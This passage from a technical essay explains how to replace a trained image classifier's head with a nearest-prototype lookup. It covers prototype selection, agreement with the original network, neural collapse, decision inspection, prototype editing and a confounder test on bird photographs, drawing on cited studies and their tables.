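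A hub can cause errors by being the nearest prototype to inputs from other classes. It also makes for poor explanations, since the same training picture appears beside many inputs that have little in common. The risk is greater when prototypes are real examples, because an odd image may happen to lie in a central position. A centroid represents a group, but it can also be too close to inputs from other classes if its own class lies near the overall mean.

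You can check for hubs by counting how many held-out inputs are assigned to each prototype and how many of those assignments are wrong. If a few prototypes get far more than their share of inputs, and many of those assignments are wrong, subtracting the overall mean and rescaling every vector to length 1 may help. All prototypes are then about equally far from the mean, which removes most of the advantage that prototypes near the mean had.

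The same count can be used to find prototypes that are never the nearest to any example. Gautam and colleagues found that most earlier networks with built-in prototypes had some, and they object that these give a false impression of what the network needs. Running k-means within each class makes such prototypes less likely, because each centroid is closer to some training examples than the class's other centroids are.

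### How to pick the prototypes

The most extensive comparison of ways to pick prototypes is in *IDEAL* (Angelov, Kangin and Zhang, 2025), a framework for classifying by prototypes on top of large pretrained encoders. Its main test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images each. Each input gets the class of its nearest prototype by Euclidean distance. The detailed tables are in the 2023 preprint, *Towards interpretable-by-design deep learning algorithms*, and the journal version repeats the preprint's main CIFAR-10 results.

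The preprint calls the activations "normalised", a word that the journal version drops. The activations cannot have had length 1, because both versions show distances between 28 and 53, and two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart.

Angelov and colleagues compared three main ways to pick prototypes:

- k-means within each class;
- a density-based method from an earlier system called xDNN, which goes through the images once and picks prototypes according to how densely the data lie around them;
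- random training images from each class.

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly with frozen encoders. The density-based method determines the number of prototypes automatically, and it produced 10 to 12 per class.

| Frozen encoder | Random, 12 per class | Density-based | k-means, 12 per class | Random, 500 per class | k-means, 500 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
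| VGG-16 | 50.13 | 70.03 | 74.48 | 65.06 | 75.94 |
| ResNet50 | 65.55 | 81.44 | 84.12 | 80.40 | 86.65 |
| ResNet101 | 78.08 | 88.13 | 90.19 | 87.66 | 91.50 |
| Vision transformer | – | 93.59 | – | 93.23 | 95.59 |

With the three older encoders, 12 k-means centroids per class beat 500 random images per class. The gap between k-means and random selection shrinks as the encoder improves. K-means is 24 points ahead for VGG-16 with 12 prototypes per class, and 2.4 points ahead for the vision transformer with 500 per class.

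The vision transformer's row overstates k-means's advantage over the density-based method, because it compares 5,000 centroids with only 112 density-based prototypes. With similar numbers of prototypes on the other encoders, k-means leads by 2 to 4.5 points. K-means doesn't lead on every dataset, though. On photographs of pets, the vision transformer reached 94.07% with k-means and 94.3% with the density-based method (96.3% according to the preprint's appendix). On Caltech-101, a set of photographs of objects, the two methods were almost equal. The density-based method is faster and doesn't require choosing the number of prototypes, so it is a reasonable alternative when k-means would take too long.

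Much of this changes when the encoder has been trained on the task. After Angelov and colleagues fine-tuned the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the original network classified 98.51% of test images correctly, the lookup with k-means centroids 98.53%, and the lookup with random images 98.56%, differences too small to be meaningful. Fine-tuning had pulled the images in each class so close together that almost any of them could serve as its prototype. This also limits how much an image's closeness to one particular prototype can explain.

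One exception is VGG-16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, which reached 75.08% accuracy with its own head. With 12 prototypes per class, the lookup reached 73.83% using k-means prototypes but only 53.83% using random images. Fine-tuning had evidently not made the 100 classes compact. The gap between random and k-means prototypes may therefore be a useful test of how tightly an encoder groups its classes, and it takes very little compute.

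Most of the gap between the lookup's 95.59% on the frozen vision transformer and the fine-tuned network's 98.51% comes from the encoder. A new head trained on the same frozen activations reached 96.08%, about half a point more than the lookup. The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, where the trained head reached 82.79% and the lookup 79.12%.

Keeping the encoder frozen also saves a lot of time. Building the k-means lookup for the vision transformer took 925 seconds, including roughly 600 to run the encoder, while fine-tuning took more than four hours. Fine-tuning can also make an encoder worse at other tasks. After the same encoder was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of its k-means lookup on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.12% to 73.49%. In a separate test, Angelov and colleagues found that frozen vision transformers were less affected by a confounder.

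A lookup can take on new classes without retraining, because it only needs to store their centroids. Angelov and colleagues added the classes of CIFAR-100 ten at a time, using a larger frozen vision transformer. After all the classes were added, the lookup classified 82.2% of images correctly, about the same as when it had them all from the start. The best earlier method they cite reached 65.86%. That method kept 1,000 training examples, while the lookup had 10,000 prototypes and a strong pretrained encoder, so the gap does not measure the value of prototypes alone.

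### How many prototypes

Accuracy usually rises with the number of prototypes, then levels off. Angelov and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a frozen ResNet101. Accuracy was 89.3% with 5 centroids per class, 90.3% with 25, 91.7% with 500 and 91.4% with 1,000. Going from 50 prototypes in total to 5,000 gained 2.4 points, but 5,000 is too many for a person to look through.

In their CIFAR-100 experiments, each class has 500 training images, so using 500 prototypes per class makes every image its own prototype, and the lookup becomes the ordinary nearest-neighbour rule. This gave 68.9% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for five centroids per class and 70.3%, the best result, for 250. Averaging a few similar images can thus work better than keeping all of them, because it removes some of their quirks.

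Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with Deep Nearest Centroids, their method of training an encoder and its centroids together. On ImageNet, a ResNet101 reached 77.31% accuracy with one centroid per class, 77.54% with two, 77.68% with three and 77.80% with four. The same network with an ordinary head reached 77.52%, so two centroids per class were enough to match it. With the same length of training, a ResNet50 version with four centroids per class reached 76.64%, and an earlier nearest-neighbour network that stores all 1.2 million training images reached 76.57%.

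Classes that mix several kinds of example need more prototypes. In the gut study, the "abnormal" class combined inflammation, damaged blood vessels and polyps. As the number of prototypes per class rose from 5 to 15, the main classifier's score rose from 0.78 to 0.85, and the simpler nearest-neighbour vote's score rose from 0.65 to 0.82. With only 5 per class, some kinds of abnormality may have had no prototype of their own.

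Gautam and colleagues suggest giving more prototypes to more complex classes. *Sparse Prototype Code* suggests that the spread of a class's activations around their centroid is a poor measure of that complexity. Among 89 ImageNet classes with nearly the same spread relative to the length of their centroids, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%.

In one experiment, the researchers applied a random rotation to each class's deviations from its centroid. This preserved the centroids and the size of the spread, but the deviations no longer pointed towards other classes in particular. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%. In the real data, then, errors occur because members of a class vary towards a few specific rivals. Classes that the lookup keeps confusing with a particular rival are probably the better candidates for extra prototypes, whatever their overall spread.

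### Averages or real examples

Angelov and colleagues consider centroids uninterpretable by themselves because each is an average, although a viewer can look at the cluster's members. The alternative is to run k-means and then replace each centroid with the training example closest to it. The image shown beside a decision is then the one the lookup compared with the input.

This costs some accuracy when the encoder is frozen. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.59% to 94.04%. The table shows the same comparison for the larger vision transformer on six datasets:

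| Dataset | Centroids | Nearest real examples | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 99.71 | 99.56 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.48 | 95.62 | 0.86 |
| Pets | 95.78 | 94.76 | 1.02 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.08 | 93.74 | 2.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.18 | 78.75 | 3.43 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 88.93 | 83.97 | 4.96 |

A real example used as a prototype has individual features that averaging would smooth out, so it is usually farther from new members of its cluster than the centroid is. If the cluster's members lie at a mean squared distance of V from the centroid, a new member's squared distance averages about V from the centroid and about 2V from a randomly chosen member. Using the member closest to the centroid gives a value between the two. The extra distance varies between prototypes, so an input that is almost equally close to two of them can be assigned to the wrong class.

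Letting several real examples vote recovers most of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the smaller vision transformer went from 94.04% with one neighbour to 94.91% with three, 95.22% with five and about 95.3% with seven or more. But a complete explanation must then show all the neighbours that voted, which is still practical with seven. Some of them may belong to other classes, and seeing this could be useful.

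The other way to recover the loss is to train the encoder around the real examples, which Wang and colleagues did with Deep Nearest Centroids. During training, their method sorts the images of each class into four clusters of roughly equal size, so that one cluster cannot absorb everything. After each small batch of images, it moves each centroid slightly towards the average of the new images in its cluster:

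p ← 0.999p + 0.001x̄,

where p is the centroid and x̄ is that average. A batch of 256 images cannot contain all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the method also keeps activations from recent batches and includes them in the clustering.

For the version with real images, they trained a ResNet50 in this way for 90 passes through the data. They then replaced each centroid with its closest training image and trained for 10 more passes so that the encoder could adapt to those images. Accuracy was 76.37%, compared with 76.49% for centroids and 76.20% for the ordinary network. The 0.12-point drop from using real images instead of centroids is much smaller than most of the drops in the table, probably largely because the encoder could adapt. Converting an existing network without retraining it may reduce accuracy more, unless its classes are already compact.

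Many systems don't need real examples as prototypes. They can keep the centroids and display the closest training images, as long as viewers know that these images illustrate an average. This is simpler and usually more accurate. Real examples are better when someone must be able to check the exact comparison, for example in a dispute over a decision. Both approaches show people training data, which Angelov and colleagues point out may be unethical or illegal with medical images.

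### What to try first

For a classifier that somebody has already trained on the task:

1. Take the activations from the last layer before the head and leave them as they are.
2. Run k-means with five centroids per class from about ten random starts, keep the best result for each class, and use Euclidean distance.
3. Try one centroid per class. If accuracy on held-out data hardly changes, keep the smaller set, since a person can look through all of it.
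4. Replace the centroids with their closest training examples. If this also costs little, the pictures can be the prototypes themselves.
5. Count how often each prototype wins. If a few dominate, subtract the overall mean, rescale the vectors to length 1 and build the lookup again.

With a general-purpose encoder not trained on the task, it makes sense to start with 10 to 25 centroids per class rather than random prototypes. An ordinary classification head trained on the same frozen activations gives a fair benchmark. If the nearest-prototype classifier scores several points below that head, more centroids may close part of the gap. If both do badly, the encoder is probably the problem, and a better one will help more than changing the prototypes.

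## Checking that the lookup decides as the network does

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy and still disagree about many inputs. Suppose a network and a lookup each classify 90 of 100 photographs correctly. If they give the same wrong answers on the same ten photographs, they agree on all 100. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on the network's ten errors and the lookup's ten, which makes 20 photographs.

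If the network's error rate is e₁ and the lookup's is e₂, the fraction of inputs they classify differently is between |e₁ − e₂| and e₁ + e₂. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, warns that comparing accuracies hides such differences. The more direct measure is agreement, the share of inputs on which both classifiers give the same class, right or wrong.

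Someone who only wants to deploy the lookup can measure just its accuracy. Its agreement with the original network also matters when people use the lookup to learn about that network or expect the two to behave the same way.

### What to measure

Overall agreement can look high even when the lookup rarely reproduces the network's mistakes, and mistakes are often what people want explained. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 inputs, in which both classifiers are 90% accurate:

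| | Lookup correct | Both wrong, same class | Lookup wrong, different class from network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network correct (900) | 860 | – | 40 |
| Network wrong (100) | 40 | 50 | 10 |

The lookup and the network give the same class to 910 of the 1,000 inputs, or 91%. They agree on 860 of the 900 inputs that the network classifies correctly, but on only 50 of the 100 that it gets wrong. For the other 50, the lookup would present examples supporting a class that the network did not choose.

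Even 91% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two classifiers with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would both be right on 81% of inputs and so agree at least that often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes a measure that corrects for this, called error consistency, which researchers designed to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. It compares the share of inputs on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, here 92%, with the 82% expected from unrelated errors. The score is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56, where 1 means that both fail on exactly the same inputs. But it counts two different wrong answers as a match, so it can't replace measuring agreement on the inputs the network gets wrong.

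These checks need held-out inputs. The network has usually learned to classify nearly all its training examples correctly, and their activations lie close to the prototypes, so agreement on the training data will be misleadingly high. The held-out set also needs to be large. A network with 97% accuracy makes only 30 errors on 1,000 inputs, and if the lookup matches 15 of them, the agreement rate on errors is 50%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. Overall agreement is easier to measure because it doesn't require labels, so anyone running the system can also compute it on the inputs the system receives in use.

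Studies of prototype classifiers mostly report accuracy. Gautam and colleagues give no agreement rate for KMEx. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (2025) presents a network that classifies by comparing an input with stored cases, and tests whether it is about as accurate as ordinary networks.

Studies of neural collapse, the tendency of each class's activations to gather around their mean late in training, measure agreement more often. Papyan and colleagues plot the share of test images on which the head and the nearest-mean rule disagree. Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, measure the same share at each layer, and *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) applies the measure to language models. These studies compare the head with a rule that uses one mean per class. They also pool the network's right and wrong answers,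 so they too don't report how often the head and the rule agree when the network is wrong.

### How KMEx compared with its network

Gautam and colleagues tested KMEx on seven datasets, including photographs of clothing (FashionMNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and simple sketches (QuickDraw). The table gives the percentage of test images that KMEx and the network each classified correctly, averaged over five runs. The last column is the sum of their error rates, which is the largest percentage of images on which they could have disagreed.

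| Dataset | Original network | KMEx | ProtoPNet | Largest possible disagreement, KMEx and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 1.2 |
| FashionMNIST | 92.4 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 15.3 |
| SVHN | 92.6 | 92.4 | 94.4 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.6 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 29.1 |
| STL-10 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 88.1 | 16.3 |
| QuickDraw | 86.5 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 26.9 |
| CelebA | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 3.2 |

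On CIFAR-10, KMEx classified about 30 fewer of the 10,000 test images correctly than the network did, but given their accuracies, the two could have disagreed on as many as 2,910 images. The actual number of disagreements is probably much lower, because both classifiers use the same activations. On MNIST, they must have agreed on at least 98.8% of images, but KMEx could still have disagreed with the network on all of the roughly 60 images the network misclassified.

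A lookup that is more accurate than the original network also decides differently from it. ProtoPNet beat the ResNet34 by 1.8 percentage points on SVHN, so the two must have disagreed on at least 1.8% of images. Those disagreements may be welcome in a new classifier, but they make ProtoPNet a worse guide to how the ResNet34 decides.

The good match in accuracy also depends on the clustering method. When Gautam and colleagues replaced k-means with bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits the data in two, accuracy fell to 75.1% on MNIST and 26.4% on QuickDraw. They suggest that the repeated splits put centroids away from the densest parts of the data. A drop this large is surprising, since almost any average taken within a compact class should work fairly well. It may partly reflect how they implemented the variant. Anyone who changes the clustering should repeat the checks.

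### Unused prototypes

A lookup may store prototypes that play no part in its decisions. To measure this, Gautam and colleagues find the nearest prototype to every training input, searching across all classes, and compute

U = 1 − (prototypes that are nearest to at least one training input) / (all prototypes).

For KMEx, U was zero on all seven datasets. For ProtoPNet it ranged from 0.16 on QuickDraw to 0.70 on CelebA. On MNIST it was 0.61, so about 30 of the 50 prototypes were never the nearest to any training image.

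Running k-means within each class almost guarantees a score of zero. A centroid can go unused only if every training vector in its cluster is closer to a centroid of another class. This is unlikely when the classes are well separated and each cluster is large, but more likely with many small clusters, some of which may lie among another class's examples. When Gautam and colleagues increased the number of prototypes on STL-10, which has only 500 training images per class, they found that some went unused.

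The comparison is somewhat unfair to ProtoPNet. Its class scores are weighted sums of similarities to many prototypes, so a prototype that is never the nearest can still affect a decision. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, found that for an average bird photograph, 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes were at least a tenth as similar to it as the closest prototype was. Gautam and colleagues also used a version of ProtoPNet with prototypes for whole images, while the original compares parts. Still, their measure does show that many of ProtoPNet's prototypes are not the best match for any image.

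A score of zero is easy for KMEx to reach too, because a prototype counts as used if it is nearest to at least one training image. The score doesn't measure whether the lookup agrees with the network.

### Do both classifiers rely on the same pixels?

Gautam and colleagues also compared relevance maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a decision. They computed the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides its value among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. For each pixel they kept the largest absolute relevance among its colour channels, then scaled the map so its values summed to 1.

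If m(i) is the relevance of pixel i for the prototype classifier and n(i) its relevance for the original network, the difference between the maps is

D = Σ_i m(i) log(m(i) / n(i)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the maps are identical. The table gives averages over 100 test images per dataset. Its last two columns show a separate robustness test, explained below.

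| Dataset | Difference from network's map: KMEx | Difference from network's map: ProtoPNet | Robustness: original network | Robustness: KMEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.130 | 0.749 | 0.397 | 0.401 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.105 | 1.071 | 0.360 | 0.379 |
| SVHN | 0.115 | 0.906 | 0.318 | 0.317 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.117 | 0.896 | 0.354 | 0.347 |
| STL-10 | 0.461 | 2.598 | 0.466 | 0.454 |
| QuickDraw | 0.088 | 0.898 | 0.688 | 0.686 |
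| CelebA | 0.717 | 4.785 | 0.671 | 0.616 |

KMEx's maps were much closer to the network's than ProtoPNet's were. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that this is expected, because KMEx keeps the network's encoder, where most of the calculation happens. ProtoPNet trains its encoder differently. A harder test would compare KMEx with other new classifiers on the same encoder, which would separate the effect of the prototypes from that of the shared layers. Similar maps also don't show that two classifiers agree, since both can rely on the same part of a photograph but assign the photograph to different classes.

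For the robustness test, the researchers replaced pixels with random noise, starting with the least relevant according to the explanation map, and tracked the probability of the predicted class. If the map is accurate, the probability should stay high until late in the process. The score is the area under the probability curve, so higher is better. KMEx did slightly better than the network on two datasets and worse on five, with the largest gap on CelebA. Gautam and colleagues conclude that KMEx does not make explanations more robust by itself, which is unsurprising because the conversion doesn't change how the encoder responds to noise.

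### Why replacing the head changes so little

The simplest reason is that training has already separated the classes. If two groups of points lie far apart, many boundaries between them will classify nearly all the points the same way.

Neural collapse gives a more exact reason. Papyan and colleagues proved that in a fully collapsed network, the head makes the same decision as the nearest-mean rule for any activation vector, including one from an input the network has never seen. This matters because the activations of new inputs do not collapse onto their class means. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained several kinds of network on five image datasets and measured how far activations lay from their class means, relative to the spread of the means. The ratio fell close to zero on the training images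 in many cases, but never on the test images. So Papyan and colleagues could find the head and the nearest-mean rule agreeing more and more on test images even though the test activations stayed scattered. Because of this scatter, a new photograph's activation will typically lie farther from its prototype than those of the training photographs shown beside it.

KMEx usually stores several prototypes per class, which that proof doesn't cover, but collapse keeps them close together. If every prototype lies within a distance r of its class mean, the distance from an input's activations to a class's nearest prototype differs from the distance to that class's mean by at most r. So the lookup can choose a different class than the nearest-mean rule only when another class's mean is less than 2r farther away than the nearest one. As the classes tighten during training, r shrinks and fewer inputs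 meet this condition.

It is unclear how much this explains the KMEx results. Gautam and colleagues trained their networks for much less time than Papyan and colleagues did. However, *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that collapse is gradual and begins before a network classifies all its training examples correctly, so partial collapse may have helped.

The effect also occurs outside image networks. Ben-Shaul and Dekel trained BERT, a language model, on four two-class text tasks and found that the nearest-mean rule came to match the network, more closely in deeper layers. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites recent proofs that wide networks collapse when trained with a penalty on large weights, and that collapse is the optimum for deep ResNets and transformers trained with penalties of this kind. A proof about the optimum doesn't establish how close a particular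 network is to it, so the network's agreement with the nearest-mean rule still has to be measured.

### When agreement is likely to be lower

A frozen general-purpose encoder has never been trained to place examples of each target class close together. In the CIFAR-100 experiment of Angelov and colleagues, a new head on frozen activations was 3.67 percentage points more accurate than the lookup, so the two disagreed on at least 3.67% of images. Given their error rates, they could have disagreed on up to 38%.

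The lookup may also disagree with the network on data from a new domain. The head and the lookup may match closely near the training data while their boundaries diverge farther out, because a small angle between two boundaries becomes a large gap at a distance. If a network was trained on daylight photographs, its activations for night photographs may fall in that outer region. High agreement on the original test set would not rule out disagreement there. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) defines a matching rate between the network and the nearest-mean rule that can be computed on any dataset. Someone moving a lookup to a new setting should compute this rate on data from that setting, using the actual prototypes instead of the means.

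A class with several distinct kinds of example may need several prototypes. The lookup's boundaries are then bent and can differ from the head's straight ones. Further training may improve agreement by drawing the activations for these kinds closer together, but the activations then lose differences between the kinds.

Hui and colleagues show how much information about the kinds within a class can be lost. Suppose a network learns to sort ten equally common kinds of image into two classes, animals and objects, with five kinds in each, and its activations collapse so that every input ends up at one of two points. No classifier using those activations could name the correct kind more than 20% of the time. They also trained real networks on two such broad classes, saved them at several stages, and retrained each saved version to recognise the individual kinds. The more collapsed versions ended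 up less accurate. A lookup can therefore agree closely with its network even when its separate prototypes for, say, cats and horses within "animal" mean very little.

### Agreement does not turn the lookup into the network

Gautam and colleagues describe KMEx as a new model, and it would still be one even if it agreed with the network on every test input. Full agreement would show that the lookup predicts the network's answers well on similar data, but it wouldn't show how the head reaches them.

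Other methods keep the original classifier and leave its predictions unchanged, so they need no agreement check. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. One breaks a trained head down into prototypes for parts of images. The other, EPIC, applies a reversible transformation to the last layer's activations so that separate channels become easier to interpret. Carretero and colleagues object that such prototypes can be no better than the features the network has already learned. KMEx has the same limit because it doesn't change the encoder either.

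To keep the original head and show prototypes beside its decisions, one can run both classifiers on every input. This adds little computation because the encoder runs only once. When the answers differ, the nearest prototype belongs to a class the network did not choose, and the display should make that clear. If this happens too often, one option is to cluster inputs by the network's predicted class instead of by their labels. This would have to use inputs from outside the training set, where the predictions and labels differ often enough to matter.

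Standard evaluations of prototype networks don't yet include agreement. Schlinge and colleagues assembled 22 measures, 13 of them new, and applied them to ProtoPNet and two later designs on datasets of birds, cars and other animals. They grouped the measures by what they test:

- whether the highlighted part of an image contains what activated the prototype;
- whether prototypes respond in the same way after small changes in brightness, noise or blur;
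- whether different prototypes respond to different things;
- whether prototypes match recognisable parts of an object instead of the background;
- how many prototypes the network needs.

They assessed performance separately, using accuracy, whether the correct class was among the top three, and the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. This makes sense for networks trained with prototypes from the start, which have no original to match. One of the 22 measures compares two sets of predictions from the same network, tracking how far the predicted class falls in the ranking after a small change to the image. For a converted network like KMEx, the same measure could compare the lookup with the original head.

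## Inspecting a decision, and whether this helps people

Agreement rates describe the lookup as a whole, but a user usually wants to understand one decision. If the lookup has called a photograph a cat, the user can read that decision in five steps:

1. Find the nearest prototype and its distance from the photograph's activations.
2. Look at the training images behind that prototype. For a centroid, include some images from the edge of its cluster, because those closest to the centre can look more alike than the cluster really is.
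3. Find the nearest prototype of any other class, and look at its training images too.
4. Compare the two distances.
5. Map the image regions that put the photograph closer to the first prototype than to the second.

Angelov and colleagues published displays that support most of these steps. They used a frozen vision transformer with real training images as prototypes, and listed the prototypes closest to each photograph with their distances. The table gives three of their examples:

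| Photograph | Lookup's answer | Distance to nearest prototype | Nearest prototype of another class | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abyssinian cat | Abyssinian (right) | 26.1 | Egyptian Mau, 27.7 | 1.6 |
| Abyssinian cat | Bengal (wrong) | 34.2 | Maine Coon, 35.4 | 1.2 |
| Deer | horse (wrong) | 37.0 | dog, 43.5 | 6.5 |

The gap measures how close the decision was, not whether it was right. Activations have to move by at least half the gap before the answer changes. By that measure, the deer photograph's answer was the most secure of the three, but it was wrong. The distance to the nearest prototype is a better warning of error here. Both misclassified photographs were much farther from their nearest prototype than the correctly classified one was from its own, and Angelov and colleagues saw the same pattern in their other examples.

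### Mapping the regions behind a decision

For encoders that average the region vectors h_1, …, h_R into the single vector z, the map in step 5 can be exact at the level of regions. If a is the nearest prototype and b is its rival, then

‖z − b‖² − ‖z − a‖² = (1/R) Σ_r (‖h_r − b‖² − ‖h_r − a‖²).

The squared lengths cancel, as they do in the calculation of the distance to the boundary, leaving an expression that is linear in h_r. The regions' values therefore average to the value for the whole image. Each region has its own share of the difference, which favours the predicted class if positive and the rival if negative.

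Suppose that the photograph at (3, 2) in the cat and dog example has four regions, whose activations average to (3, 2):

| Region's activations | Squared distance to cat prototype (2, 1) | Squared distance to dog prototype (5, 4) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 25 | 24 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| (3, 2) | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| (6, 4) | 25 | 1 | −24 |

The differences average 6, the same as the difference for the whole photograph (8 − 2). The first two regions contributed most to the answer "cat", while the last one favoured "dog". A user could check whether the first two regions contain the animal or the sofa it is sitting on.

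A map of squared distances to the cat prototype alone would not add up in this way. The four regions' squared distances average 7, but the whole photograph's squared distance is 2. The extra 5 measures how much the regions differ from one another. It is the same for every prototype, so subtracting the squared distances to two prototypes cancels it.

A strong cell in the map gives only a rough location, because in late layers a region's activations depend on pixels well outside its own cell. Many vision transformers don't average their regions, so their maps have to rely on estimates such as the relevance maps that Gautam and colleagues used. With any encoder, the user can test the map by covering the highlighted region and running the lookup again. If the answer stays the same, the region mattered less than the map indicated.

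### What a wrong decision can reveal

The lookup can be right when an image's official label is wrong. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) searched the test sets of two digit collections for images whose neighbours strongly supported a class other than the official label, as measured by a credibility score. They found a handwritten 4 labelled 9 and a house-number 5 labelled 1. Other cases were ambiguous: one writer had apparently corrected a 5 into a 0, and two house-number images were labelled with a digit that had been cropped off at the left edge. The same search found no wrong labels in a set of traffic signs.

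Overlapping classes can also cause errors. In one display from Angelov and colleagues, the lookup classified a photograph labeled "chair" as a "Windsor chair", and all three of the closest prototypes were Windsor chairs. A Windsor chair is a chair, so adding prototypes would not solve this problem, and someone has to decide what the two classes mean.

A third possibility is that the lookup lacks a prototype for some kind of example. If it classifies a flying sparrow as a swallow, the user should look at the sparrow prototypes. If they all show perched birds, the next step is to check whether the training set contains flying sparrows. If it does, using more clusters may give them their own prototype. If it doesn't, someone has to collect photographs of them.

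The most worrying case is a confounder, a feature that often appears with a class in the training data but isn't part of it. The images behind a prototype may share such a feature, such as a watermark or a patch of sea. A single decision can only suggest that the network relies on it. To test this, the user can remove the feature from some images, or add it to images of other classes, and see whether the network's answers change.

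### Changing the prototypes without retraining

The lookup keeps its examples outside the encoder, so a user can correct some errors by editing the stored prototypes:

- **Remove an example.** If the prototype is a real image, delete it. If it is a centroid, take the example out of the cluster and compute the average again.
- **Relabel an example.** Move it to a cluster of the correct class and update both centroids.
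- **Add an example.** Run it through the encoder and store its activations with its label, either as a new prototype or as part of an existing cluster.

Editing a single example affects centroids much less than real-image prototypes. Removing an example x from a cluster of n examples with centroid m moves the centroid by ‖x − m‖/(n − 1). Removing the cat at (2, 0) from its two-member cluster moves the centroid from (2, 1) to (2, 2). In a cluster of 1,000, removing an example at a distance of 10 from the centroid would move it by about 0.01. Correcting one label in a large cluster will therefore rarely change a decision, but correcting a systematic labelling error might.

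Adding a prototype is riskier, because it determines the label of every input that is closer to it than to any other prototype. An unusual sparrow photograph added to fix one error could cause photographs of finches to be classified as sparrows. Accuracy on held-out data is therefore worth measuring again after each round of edits.

Editing the stored examples does not change the encoder, which matters most when someone has to delete data for legal reasons. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* that removing a picture from the stored examples is not enough if the encoder also learned from it. They therefore train the encoder only on abstract shapes and textures generated by simple programs. The real photographs are then only in the store, where a user can delete them completely.

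Encoders of this kind are much less accurate than those trained on ImageNet. With a nearest-neighbour vote over stored photographs, the best one that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested classified 37.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while the same design trained on ImageNet reached 68.9%. On 200 bird species, the figures were 27.1% and 55.2%. The researchers also found that fewer than 0.6% of the stored ImageNet pictures would change any test prediction if removed individually. Even in a lookup that keeps every example, most single deletions therefore leave every test prediction unchanged.

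Editing the lookup also leaves the original network unchanged. If a mislabelled image led both classifiers to the same error, an edit may correct the lookup while the network still makes it. The two will then agree less often, so anyone using the lookup to understand the network should keep an unedited copy.

### Painted squares on bird photographs

Angelov and colleagues tested how a confounder affects a lookup, using data from *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli and colleagues, 2022). The data have 150 original training photographs and 132 test photographs of five bird species. For three of the species, every training photograph has a square painted on it in a colour assigned to that species, such as blue for the crested auklet. The test photographs have no squares, so a classifier that relies on them will do badly.

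Angelov and colleagues built lookups with 15 prototypes in total, using both frozen encoders and encoders they had fine-tuned for 15 passes through the photographs marked with squares. They then did the same with the original photographs. Each cell of the table gives two F1 scores, the first for training on photographs with squares and the second for training on those without.

| Classifier | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
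|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network with its own head | 73.99 / 83.66 | 70.42 / 83.49 | 69.06 / 93.92 |
| Centroids, frozen encoder | 78.52 / 80.01 | 76.68 / 80.10 | 80.70 / 90.67 |
| Centroids, fine-tuned encoder | 73.19 / 81.98 | 67.16 / 79.38 | 66.58 / 92.85 |
| Real images, frozen encoder | 64.13 / 72.11 | 67.68 / 72.64 | 82.88 / 88.57 |
| Real images, fine-tuned encoder | 71.00 / 78.90 | 69.03 / 80.05 | 73.99 / 92.80 |

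With the vision transformer and centroids, the squares lowered the fine-tuned lookup's score by 26 points and the frozen one's by 10. This is probably because fine-tuning trains an encoder to respond to anything that predicts the species, and the squares predict it perfectly. Angelov and colleagues support this explanation by comparing the activations of all the training and test photographs. The activations of the marked training photographs were farther from those of the test photographs with the fine-tuned encoder than with the frozen one.

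However, their conclusion that fine-tuning gives "consistently inferior" results under confounding is too strong. With real images as prototypes, the fine-tuned VGG-16 scored almost seven points higher than the frozen one, and the fine-tuned ResNet-50 scored slightly higher too. The frozen vision transformer was also susceptible to confounding, since its centroids came from photographs with squares in them. The test is also small, and each test photograph accounts for less than one percentage point of accuracy.

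The table also shows that replacing the head with prototypes does not protect against a confounder. The improvement came from the encoder, and centroid lookup on the fine-tuned vision transformer did slightly worse than the network's own head.

A photograph of a black-footed albatross, a species that had squares in training, shows what a user would see. With the fine-tuned encoder, the three closest prototypes were all sooty albatrosses, a similar species without squares, at distances of 39.18, 39.35 and 39.44. With the frozen encoder, the closest prototype was a black-footed albatross at 39.12, so the answer was right, but only narrowly, because a sooty albatross came next at 39.14.

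To find the cause of the error, a user would have to look at the losing black-footed albatross prototypes and notice that each has a square that the new photograph lacks. The prototypes of the winning class, sooty albatross, have no squares, so a display limited to that class would not show the cause.

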